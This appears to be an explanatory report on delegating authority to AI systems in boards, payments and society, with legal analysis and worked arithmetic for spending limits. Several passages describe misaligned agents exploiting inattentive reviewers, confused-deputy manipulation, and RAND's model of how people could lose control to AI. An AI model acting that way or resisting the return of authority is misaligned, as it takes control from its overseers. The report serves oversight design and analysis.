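Loyalty is harder to judge because, although a program has no shares, relatives or career, the people who build and run it have interests of their own. SKAI runs on a computer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The fund's rules bar directors from voting on matters where they have a conflict of interest. A human director whose office, equipment and technical staff came from Kazakhtelecom would probably have to abstain from voting on that company's budget, and it isn't clear why SKAI should be exempt.

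### How much directors may delegate

Directors can't run a large company by themselves, and the law doesn't require them to. Under Delaware's statute, the business is to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. The board of the packaging manufacturer can therefore hand all routine purchasing to managers, who could presumably use software that picks suppliers and sends the orders.

Some decisions have to stay with the board. In Delaware, the board must itself approve a merger agreement before the shareholders vote on it. It can delegate some of its powers to a committee, but a committee consists of directors, who must be natural persons. An AI system can therefore analyse and recommend a merger, but the directors have to approve it.

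Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The legislature had human experts in mind. A board that relies on an AI system's valuation would have a stronger claim to this protection if an officer or outside adviser had checked the valuation and presented it as their own work, because the directors would then be relying on a person whose competence they could assess.

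Directors who delegate may trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must keep supervising and know enough about the business to do so. English judges set out these duties after Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses in Singapore. Delaware courts similarly require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and to respond to warning signs.

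For the manufacturer's purchasing system, this would plausibly mean that the directors choose it carefully, limit its spending, get regular reports on late deliveries and unusual orders, and act when the reports show problems. They wouldn't have to check each order. But they couldn't excuse themselves by saying that nobody on the board understood the system, since ignorance of the business was part of what went wrong at Barings.

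Under British law, a person who has not been formally appointed to a board, but whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, is called a shadow director and can owe some of the same duties as a director. A program can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person. If a board always followed its AI system's recommendations, a court might ask whether whoever controlled the system was a shadow director. However, the law makes an exception for professional advice, and I know of no case that settles the question.

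### Should the law allow AI directors?

One argument in favour is freedom of contract. If a company's owners know what they are getting and want an AI system on the board, it isn't obvious why the law should stop them, since they will bear most of any losses. An AI director could also read every page of the board papers, which human directors often don't, and it wouldn't go along with a bad acquisition out of friendship with the chief executive.

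A more careful version keeps somebody answerable for the vote. In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), the American law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that companies should be able to hire a firm to act as their board. They were not writing about AI systems, but the idea applies to them too. A professional firm could hold the seat and use a program to help it decide how to vote. Shareholders could then sue the firm, which would have assets, insurance and a reputation to protect. The argument that a program can't be accountable is much weaker against this arrangement, provided the firm can't escape liability by going bankrupt.

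Apart from accountability, the main argument against AI directors is that a company can get nearly all of the benefit without giving the system a vote. An AI adviser can do the same reading and analysis and ask the same blunt questions. As the arithmetic above shows, the vote matters only when the human directors are almost evenly divided. Those are the decisions the directors most need to argue out, and the ones most exposed to legal challenge.

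Directors can ignore advice more easily than a vote against them in the minutes, but a board could get the same effect as a vote by recording the system's recommendation and the directors' reasons for rejecting it. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi did something similar in 2024, when it made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer that analyses discussions as they happen but doesn't vote. Kazakhstan's government could probably remove the legal problem by giving SKAI the same status, and the board would lose very little.

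Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that an AI system could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. This risk remains if the system only advises the board and has no vote. If several companies in an industry used the same model, their boards might make the same mistake at the same time.

### Lloyds' assistant and Albania's Diella

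Most boards that use AI systems use them for advice. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that directors and executives use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before important meetings, and to reduce human bias. The agent has no seat on the board, so nobody can challenge a resolution because of its vote, and the bank's directors are responsible for the decisions they make with its help.

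Other boards have gone a little further. One director has an AI system argue against every proposed acquisition, so that no board member has to play devil's advocate. McEnteggart said that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. On a board of six people, an assistant that breaks a tie has the same effect as SKAI's vote, but the vote count doesn't show its influence. AI systems with a formal vote remain "very uncommon", according to Freebairn.

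Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions should stay with people. That figure doesn't show how many boards have decided. Board Intelligence has an interest in the subject because it sells AI software to boards, but its chief executive, Pippa Begg, opposes giving AI a formal vote, which she calls "a dangerous leap".

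Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders and make them free of corruption.

Diella's legal powers were much smaller than its title suggested. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be someone who could stand for parliament, which rules out a program. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore took office with no authority of its own to award contracts, and Rama answered for whatever it did. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. Their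 work would also be advisory, taking notes and suggesting replies in debates.

| | SKAI | Lloyds' assistant | Diella, as set up in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Board member | None | Minister |
| Formal authority | One vote, of doubtful legality | None | None of its own |
| Known work | Reported procurement figures; voted, with no published record of how | Plans agendas and analyses material before meetings | Helped people obtain official documents |
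| Who answers for the result | The human directors and the government | The bank's directors | The Prime Minister |

The systems' titles are a poor guide to their influence. The Lloyds assistant has the lowest position of the three, but it helps plan the agenda and so helps determine which questions the directors can vote on.

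## Frameworks for delegating authority in steps

An organisation can use an AI system as both adviser and decision-maker. It can let the system decide small matters, make it ask about larger ones, and move the line between the two as it learns how well the system performs. Since 2025, researchers and the government of Singapore have published several frameworks for doing this. They are proposals, so it helps to try them on one example. Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent that compares each supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, then approves or withholds payment.

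### How often the agent has to ask

One way to grade an agent is by what it leaves for its user to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, which might look like this in the payments office:

| User's role | How the office handles invoices |
|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk does the work and asks the agent for help, such as finding the matching order |
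| Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for advice, for example about a disputed delivery |
| Approver | The agent pays alone and stops only when it is stuck or a payment is on a list of exceptions |
| Observer | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch the agent off |

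Feng's fourth role, the "approver", sees only the exceptions, and the agent decides the rest. The name is misleading because it suggests a manager who signs every payment, which would be level 5 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses four similar levels. At the second level, the agent needs approval before it makes a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

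Feng and his co-authors argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The manufacturer could make a highly capable agent ask for approval before every action, or let a crude program pay the same rent every month without asking anyone. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take, as IMDA does. This second distinction matters for payments because an agent that can pay only the bank accounts already on file is much less useful to a fraudster than one that can also change the account details, even if both work unsupervised.

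### Which payments to hand over

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want a team to justify using an agent before giving it any authority. An agent makes sense if nobody can set the steps in advance, the information is messy, and the work crosses several computer systems. The team must also be able to check progress and limit the harm, and it must state beforehand how much the agent has to outperform a simpler method. If a fixed workflow already does the job, the team should keep it.

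This test would probably remove most of the payments agent's work. When an invoice matches the order and the delivery record exactly, an ordinary program can pay it. The agent is useful for invoices that don't match, such as those involving a partial delivery or a surcharge that the supplier explained in an email.

For agents that pass, Arora and colleagues propose a written "Agentic Delegation Policy" that sorts actions into three tiers. Their main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. Subordinate agents handle medication, insurance and appointments, and patient instructions, and a clinician settles any conflict between them. To justify its use, the system would have to cut discharge delays and medication-list errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

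| Tier | Hospital agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts without review | Reads charts, compares medication lists, looks up appointments | Matches invoices and pays small ones to known accounts |
| Advisory: proposes, and a person approves | Drafts discharge instructions | Proposes larger payments |
| Prohibited: never acts | Signs discharge orders, sends instructions to patients, changes standing medication orders | Changes bank details or its own limits |

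The hospital agent's autonomous tier contains only reading and comparing, but it still gives the agent some authority over what the clinician checks. If the agent misses a conflict between two medication lists, the clinician may never hear of it. The hospital should therefore test this tier as carefully as the others.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), starts from eleven features of a task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. It recommends that whoever delegates a task keep splitting it until someone can check the result of each part, then give each part to a suitable person or AI system. For example, a program can check whether an invoice names the bank account on file, but the manager who ordered a consultant's report should judge whether it was worth $8,000.

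In their full proposal, agents bid for tasks in an open market and build up reputations. A firm with one payments agent needs little of this. But they also warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and that applies to the firm too. A 99% success rate on invoices that match exactly is weak evidence of how the agent will handle disputed ones.

Responsibility follows the chain of contracts. Suppose the payments agent uses an outside service to read scanned invoices, and the service misreads $1,200 as $12,000. The manufacturer claims the $10,800 overpayment from the agent's vendor, which then claims it from the reading service. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. In practice, a company or an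 insurer would have to accept the liability. If the vendor's terms exclude such losses, the manufacturer may have to bear the $10,800 itself.

### A spending limit from three numbers

The tiers leave open how large a "small" payment is. For a rough answer, suppose that the agent alone gets 4% of payments wrong, that a decision reviewed by a clerk is wrong 1% of the time, and that each review costs $30. If a wrong decision costs the company L, the expected cost of a payment is 0.04L without review and 0.01L + 30 with it. Delegation is cheaper when

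0.04L < 0.01L + 30,

which means when L is below $1,000. In general, with e for the agent's error rate, h for the error rate after review and R for the cost of a review, the limit is

R / (e − h).

This is the earlier rule for when an agent should refer a decision to a person, rearranged to give a limit.

| Agent's error rate | Largest loss at which delegation is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 4% | $1,000 |
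| 2% | $3,000 |
| 1.5% | $6,000 |
| 1.1% | $30,000 |

Halving the agent's error rate from 4% to 2% triples the limit, and the limit grows without bound as the agent's error rate approaches that of reviewed decisions. Small mistakes in measuring the error rate can therefore change the limit a lot. If the agent makes four errors in 200 test payments, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5% the limit would be $750, while at 0.5% the agent would be more accurate than the reviewed decisions and would need no limit on these grounds. A cautious company would assume 5% until it had more data.

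The company also has to measure the reviewers, since people often make a good system's results worse. If the clerks approve everything unread, reviewed decisions are also wrong 4% of the time and, by the formula, the company should delegate every payment, whatever its size. Such a review does waste $30 each time, but for large payments the company would do better to fix the review than to abolish it.

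### Losses that the sum leaves out

L is the loss from a mistake, which can differ greatly from the invoice amount. If the agent pays a $5,000 invoice twice, a long-standing supplier will probably return the money, and the loss may be $200 in staff time. If it sends $1,500 to a criminal's account, the money is probably gone. A $1,000 limit on losses would let the agent pay the $5,000 invoice without approval but not make the $1,500 payment. A limit on invoice size set between $1,500 and $5,000 would do the reverse.

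The sum also treats each mistake as a separate event, although software can repeat one fault many times. After an update, the agent might start reading a discount as a surcharge and overpay 600 invoices by $150 each. The errors would total $90,000, though each is far below the limit. The company can guard against this with a second limit on the agent's total payments. If the agent may pay out $20,000 a day and someone checks the accounts every five working days, a fault can affect at most $100,000 before anyone looks. Checking twice as often would halve that amount, as would halving the daily limit.

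The agent's 4% error rate is an average over ordinary invoices, and it doesn't apply when outsiders manipulate the agent. A fraudster who finds wording that always fools the agent raises its error rate on his invoices to 100%. If a clerk would catch 99% of those invoices, the limit for them should be about $30. The fraudster can also stay under a fixed limit by sending invoices for $990. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the general problem, known as the "confused deputy", in which someone without authority tricks a program into misusing its valid permissions. The company can't recognise every fraudulent invoice in advance, but it can send any new account or change of bank details to a person, whatever the amount.

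Finally, the company may not bear the loss. Suppose the agent wrongly holds back $900 from a small haulage firm. The manufacturer might pay a $20 late fee, while the haulier can't pay a driver. If L includes only the $20, the calculation favours delegation partly because it leaves out the haulier's losses. The manufacturer should include those losses and give suppliers a person to contact who can release a payment.

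### Moving the limit as evidence arrives

A fixed limit will go out of date as the agent, the suppliers and the fraudsters change. The company could instead update its estimate of the agent's error rate, and the limit with it, after each batch of checked payments. Suppose its starting estimate counts as 4 errors in 100 payments, and it then checks 400 payments and finds 4 errors. The new estimate is 8 errors in 500, or 1.6%, and the limit rises to $5,000.

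Then the agent makes 8 errors in the next 100 payments. The running estimate rises to 16 errors in 600 payments, or about 2.7%, and the limit falls to $1,800. If the agent's error rate has really risen to 8%, the limit should be about $430, but a running average responds slowly to sudden changes.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that allows for such changes. At each step, the organisation has a recommendation from the AI system and another from an established method, and it acts on a mixture:

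action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

Here α is the AI system's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. The policy uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, to update its probability estimates for hidden conditions that can change over time. It lowers α when those estimates are uncertain, are shifting quickly or point to expensive outcomes. It does not raise α just because the AI system says it is confident.

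Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI system. These are the average annual returns:

| AI system | AI in full control | Dixon's policy | Established method alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −0.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Fragile | −2.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Improving | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Excellent | 8.9% | 6.1% | 4.7% |

With the fragile system, the policy cut the average worst fall in the portfolio's value from about 35% to 12.5%, but with the excellent one, it reduced returns by 2.8 percentage points a year.

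Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy came first for three of the four kinds of AI system, but when the AI was persistently poor, a rule that moved quickly back towards the established method did better. The scoring favoured Dixon's policy because it penalised delegating authority under uncertainty, which the policy is built to avoid. On risk-adjusted returns alone, the policy only tied for first place with a rule based on a confidence threshold.

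A company can hold a mixture of two portfolios but can't partly approve an invoice, so for payments α would have to become a spending limit or the share of invoices that the agent handles alone. Delegating more payments also leaves the company with less evidence, because it learns the error rate only from payments that somebody checks. It could solve this by checking a random one in 20 of the payments that the agent makes alone. With 2,000 such payments a month, the 100 checks would cost $3,000.

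Put together, the frameworks suggest these rules for the payments agent:

| Event | Change in the agent's authority |
|---|---|
| A random sample supports a higher limit | A named manager may raise it by one step |
| The vendor updates the model, or the company adds a tool | The limit drops until the agent passes its tests again |
| Errors jump, or payments look unusual | Software suspends the agent at once, and a person investigates |
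| An outsider has taken control of the agent | The company cancels its permissions and those of any agent it uses |

The first rule follows IMDA's advice to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. For the second, Arora and colleagues would retest both the agent's accuracy and the boundaries between tiers after an upgrade. A new model might match invoices better but also be more likely to pay one that it should have referred. The last two rules are versions of the "circuit breakers" that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which automatically cancel permissions throughout a chain of agents.

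It makes sense to widen authority slowly and withdraw it fast. Suspending a good agent for a day takes up some clerks' time, while leaving a faulty one running could cost the company $20,000. But a circuit breaker is useful only if people can take over. If the agent was handling 100 payments a day and the remaining clerks can review only 30, honest suppliers will wait for their money. The clerks may also be out of practice, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI system could do.

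### Limits that the vendor has already set

The manufacturer can write any payment policy it likes, but the vendor's alignment training may stop the model from recommending what the policy requires. Park calls the range of recommendations that a customer can realistically get from a model its "behavioural feasible set". If the model picks its favourite of two options with probability p under neutral wording, the smallest shift that could make it favour the other is

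½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This distance between two sets of probabilities is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%, so a strong default is much harder to reverse than a weak one.

A customer can't see how far the vendor's training lets a model's recommendations shift, so Park tested whether pressure reversed them. Each of his 20 scenarios set a cautious option against one that served a business goal. In one, contamination at a food plant is within legal limits but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. Park collected 50 answers under neutral wording and 50 each under pressure from shareholders, competitors and a financial crisis. He then counted reversals among the cases where the model had at first favoured the cautious option.

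| Model | Recommendations that pressure reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

Neither GPT nor Claude reversed a recommendation about physical safety or honesty. They differed most when third parties' interests were at stake. In those cases, GPT reversed 7 of its 9 recommendations under pressure, and Claude reversed 1.

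In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with a stake in a business decision. The version without alignment training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. With alignment training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The two versions favoured different groups, but their rankings were about as unequal.

These results need careful interpretation. Even where the original Llama model favoured caution, it did so only slightly, so its choice was easy to change. Rigidity also isn't always a fault. The pressure messages announced a crisis or a duty to shareholders but gave no new facts about, say, the contamination, and a food company might well want an adviser that doesn't change its recommendation in response. Park also used small models and deliberately simple prompts, and tested no models that an organisation had aligned for itself. A detailed written policy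 might have moved the models further.

Still, the vendor's choices could affect the manufacturer's payments. Suppose the company runs short of cash and its board decides to take the full 60 days its contracts allow to pay every supplier. A model with strong defaults about how to treat third parties might keep recommending that small firms be paid early. The company can settle this by fixing the payment date in ordinary software. But disputed invoices need judgement, so the vendor's defaults may in effect become company policy on disputes. Park recommends testing for such defaults before delegating and again whenever the vendor updates the model. The people responsible for payment policy should see the results before the company picks a vendor.

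### Has anyone tested the frameworks?

No published trial seems to have shown that organisations using one of these frameworks make better decisions, or lose less money, than similar organisations that don't. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. Arora and colleagues developed their policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and describe testing it on real systems as the next step. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies from firms such as the bank OCBC. Case studies can show how a company applied the advice, but not what would have happened without it.

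The frameworks also borrow from one another, which can make them look better established than they are. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Reusing the levels spreads a useful vocabulary but doesn't test whether they predict harm.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) scored the autonomy of AI agents and examined whether it affected results in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from each other. Autonomy was only weakly related to costs. It helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those closer to the customer. If that holds outside the game, a manufacturer shouldn't pick one level of autonomy for all its supply-chain agents.

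Buyers often lack the basic data they need to place an agent in a tier. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

Some parts of the frameworks need less evidence than others. A cap on total payments limits the company's losses by arithmetic, provided that the payment system enforces it. Other parts rest on claims about behaviour that could easily be wrong, such as that reputation scores predict good conduct or that reviewers stay alert when they see only the exceptions.

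### Limits that rise by habit

Authority granted in steps may increase simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an AI agent makes 300 payments a quarter and lets through a serious fraud once in 2,000 payments on average. It has an 86% chance of avoiding a serious fraud for a quarter and a 55% chance of avoiding one for a year. A manager who doubles the payment limit after each clean quarter will therefore, more often than not, raise it from $1,000 to $16,000 within a year, although the agent hasn't improved.

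An AI system can also gain authority in practice while its written limit stays the same, if clerks stop reading the payments they approve. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this, and how a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might exploit an inattentive user to get approval for riskier actions. They didn't measure how often either happens, so the objection rests on plausible reasoning and on evidence that people rely too much on automation.

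Asking for approval more often could weaken oversight. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start to approve them by habit. They would let routine, low-risk work through without interruption and demand more effort from the reviewer when the system is uncertain or the case is unusual, for example by requiring a written reason.

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly and monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A falling override rate could mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that the clerks have stopped checking, and the agreement rate of the recruiter who confirmed 200 rejections an hour was ambiguous in the same way. Response times can help show whether the clerks are still checking the invoices, and planting a few false ones would test this more directly.

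The manufacturer could keep the limit from drifting by making the agent's authority expire. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's model, tools or working environment changed. The limit could still drift through habit without any of these changing, so the manufacturer would need an expiry date as well. It could write down in advance that the limit rises to $3,000 only if a random sample of 1,000 payments contains no more than 10 errors, and that it returns to $1,000 after six months unless the internal auditors renew it. If they forget to, the agent will ask for approval more often.

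## The dispute over whether AI should ever have the final say

Under the formula for the payments agent, the spending limit rises as the agent's record improves and disappears once the agent makes fewer mistakes than the people who review it. Some people think certain decisions should stay with humans even then, and the heads of several AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. They were mostly discussing society as a whole and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, but a company considering an AI chief executive faces a smaller version of the same question.

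### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He was reacting to Anthropic's breakthrough with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also accused the industry of a "particular form of lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar point earlier that month. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to promise people a cure for cancer if the price is any say over their own future (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

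Neither man named Anthropic, but Axios did on 25 November. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside the company, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions had told her this was a consensus among some employees, but she did not say how many. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

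Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up its legitimacy or its self-determination to become more efficient or more secure. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Both the report and the denial could be accurate. The headline was about free will, but the report's claim was that some employees favour giving AI some decision-making power. Amodei denied holding the view in the headline, but that doesn't tell us what his employees think. His earlier remarks are mixed. In a February interview he said of decisions critical to life or safety that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even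 if people make worse decisions. Some of the other remarks she collected, such as that AI systems will one day lead research and order humans around, are forecasts, not recommendations. The Straits Times notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

Amodei mainly defended himself by distinguishing AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea", the words Altman had used about a gradual handover. He described his view of the second as mixed, giving the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said more automation would often be desirable and save lives, but some uses might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs, or to keep AI from building its own successors without enough supervision.

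Running a company fits neither category well. The packaging manufacturer's chief executive completes tasks, such as negotiating a lease, but she also governs in a small way, because she sets rules for several hundred people and can decide which of them lose their jobs.

Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei on this point. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen each limit only after showing that the safeguards are good enough. They also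 cite OpenAI's September training pause as evidence that the company has already made sacrifices for caution. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

The proposed limits would also apply to AI systems' capabilities rather than their authority, so even if the AI companies agree on them, an organisation still has to decide what its systems may do without human approval.

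### Lives lost by keeping the decision

Cars illustrate the argument for handing control to AI. Suppose human drivers kill 50 people a year in a city, and driverless cars making the same trips would kill 10. Keeping the human drivers would then mean 40 more deaths a year. Most of those people never agreed to risk their lives for somebody else's freedom to drive, and a pedestrian hit by a tired driver gains nothing from that driver's freedom to choose. According to Mills, Amodei and others conclude that once AI demonstrably prevents such harm better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

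Letting the system decide but keeping a person who can overrule it may not help, because that person may overrule it when it is right. In the experiments on human review, people made the strongest systems' decisions worse on average, so giving a person the final say could mean losing some of the 40 lives that the better system would have saved.

This argument is strong if its premise is true. But software can repeat one fault many times, as with the payments agent, so the evidence also has to cover rare failures, such as an update that makes 100,000 cars misread the same road sign.

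Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand over control to AI, even though they don't want this to happen. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who said that he would prefer a different outcome to rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option after superintelligence. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, calls this attitude "the silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay that grew out of a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said in the lecture that people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, not necessarily because they think it is good. He despises the view and thinks its adherents have overestimated the speed of change. He argued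 that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

Ball is right that predicting something does not justify it, but anyone who rejects a handover still needs an alternative that would survive competition from those who accept it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, opposes a handover but complains that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", because he thinks all the known alternatives look even worse in some way once superintelligence exists. He concludes that it would be close to insane to keep trying to build superintelligence without a better plan. Wang similarly finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are.

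### Legitimacy and the power to take authority back

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision, as distinct from the ability to make it well. A candidate who loses an election has no right to govern, even if she would have governed better than the winner. Amodei similarly said he would reject autocracy even if it made decisions more efficiently. If this is correct, no test score can give an AI system the right to rule, because tests measure only ability.

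People also have an interest in choosing for themselves, even when they choose worse. A patient, for example, may refuse an operation that her doctor recommends. This argument is strongest when the person choosing bears most of the consequences, so it is stronger for the patient than for a driver, whose choices also put others at risk.

Delegation can still be legitimate, though. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, partly because they expect the banks to do it better, and the arrangement is legitimate because parliament chose it and can end it. A public could in principle authorise an AI system in the same way, but the legitimacy of doing so would depend largely on whether the public could really withdraw the authority later.

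In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to take power back from AI systems. The systems in control would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of procedures that depend on them would be slow and expensive. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon built a model of group decisions to track how people could lose control step by step. They distinguish between taking people out of a decision, giving AI systems a say in it (as with SKAI's seat on the Samruk-Kazyna board), and letting AI systems choose the options that people see. The last is the hardest to notice, because people don't know which options they weren't shown. The model shows how people could lose control, but not how likely that is.

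In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue on safety grounds that the risks to people grow with the control people give up. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond any limits people set in advance. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found the mistake by comparing the reports from separate warning systems.

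The false alarm is a good argument for a human check where an error would be catastrophic and people have a second source of information. It doesn't show that human checks help on balance. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched off emergency pumps that were working correctly. Mitchell's objection is also narrower than it sounds. A payments agent that can't raise its own limit isn't fully autonomous in her sense, so a company could accept her argument and still let the agent pay small invoices. Her objection rests on risk, so better evidence of safety could weaken it without affecting the objection from legitimacy.

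### Delegating the task and keeping the goal

A passenger in a driverless car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. This suggests a compromise in which people delegate tasks whose results they can measure and keep the choice of goals. It is close to Amodei's distinction, and it would let a city save the 40 lives while people still decide where to go.

It is harder to apply inside a company, because a goal rarely settles every choice that matters. Suppose the packaging manufacturer has to cut costs and will dismiss 300 people. An AI system compares two plans:

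| | Close one factory | Cut jobs at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Annual saving | £12 million | £9 million |
| People still out of work after a year | 200 | 80 |

Closing the factory saves £3 million more each year than the other plan but leaves 120 more people in long-term unemployment. It is the better plan only if the company considers each extra case of long-term unemployment less bad than losing £25,000 a year. Even if the system perfectly predicted the savings and unemployment under both plans, it would have no basis for deciding how much weight to give each case. If the directors tell it only to "cut costs", they implicitly give unemployment no weight, perhaps without noticing.

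The directors could keep the choice of goals by setting the figure themselves, or by asking for both plans and choosing one. The second is probably better, since few people can name such a figure until they see what depends on it. But the system would still choose which two plans to present, and may leave out a third, such as shorter hours for everyone, so the directors also need to ask what it left out.

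### How far the driving analogy goes

Companies make some decisions that resemble driving and others that don't:

| Decision | Similar cases | When the result is known | Agreement on what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Millions of trips | Usually at once | High: injuries and deaths |
| Paying an invoice | Thousands a year | Within weeks or months | High: money lost |
| Buying a company | A few each decade | After several years | Partial: profit, but compared with what? |
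| Dismissing 300 people | Very few | After years, and differently for each person | Low |

The number of cases matters because small samples can't separate skill from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between people and an AI system at the usual 5% level, a tester needs roughly this many observations of each:

7.84 × (variance for people + variance for AI) / (difference between their averages)²

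For rare events such as crashes, the variance is about equal to the rate. If people have four injury crashes per million miles and the system has two, comparing them requires 7.84 × 6 / 4, or about 12 million miles of driving from each. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in four months.

Suppose 50% of a chief executive's acquisitions succeed and an AI system would raise this to 60%. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), so the tester needs 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 acquisitions each from the chief executive and the AI system. A company that makes three per decade would take almost 1,300 years to make 385.

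Even in driving, fatal errors are much harder to measure than injuries. If people cause one death per 100 million miles and the system causes half as many, a tester needs about 4.7 billion miles of driving from each to detect the difference, which would take the same fleet around 130 years. Larger fleets can solve this problem for cars. Pooling many companies' records helps less with acquisitions, because the companies differ and nobody can see how a buyer would have done without the purchase.

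Some acquisitions are more routine. A chain that buys 50 dental practices a year, all of similar size, could learn quite quickly whether a system picks good ones. For a rare merger, a company could test parts of the system's analysis, such as forecasts of how many customers will leave in the first year, and give the system authority over those estimates without letting it approve the deal.

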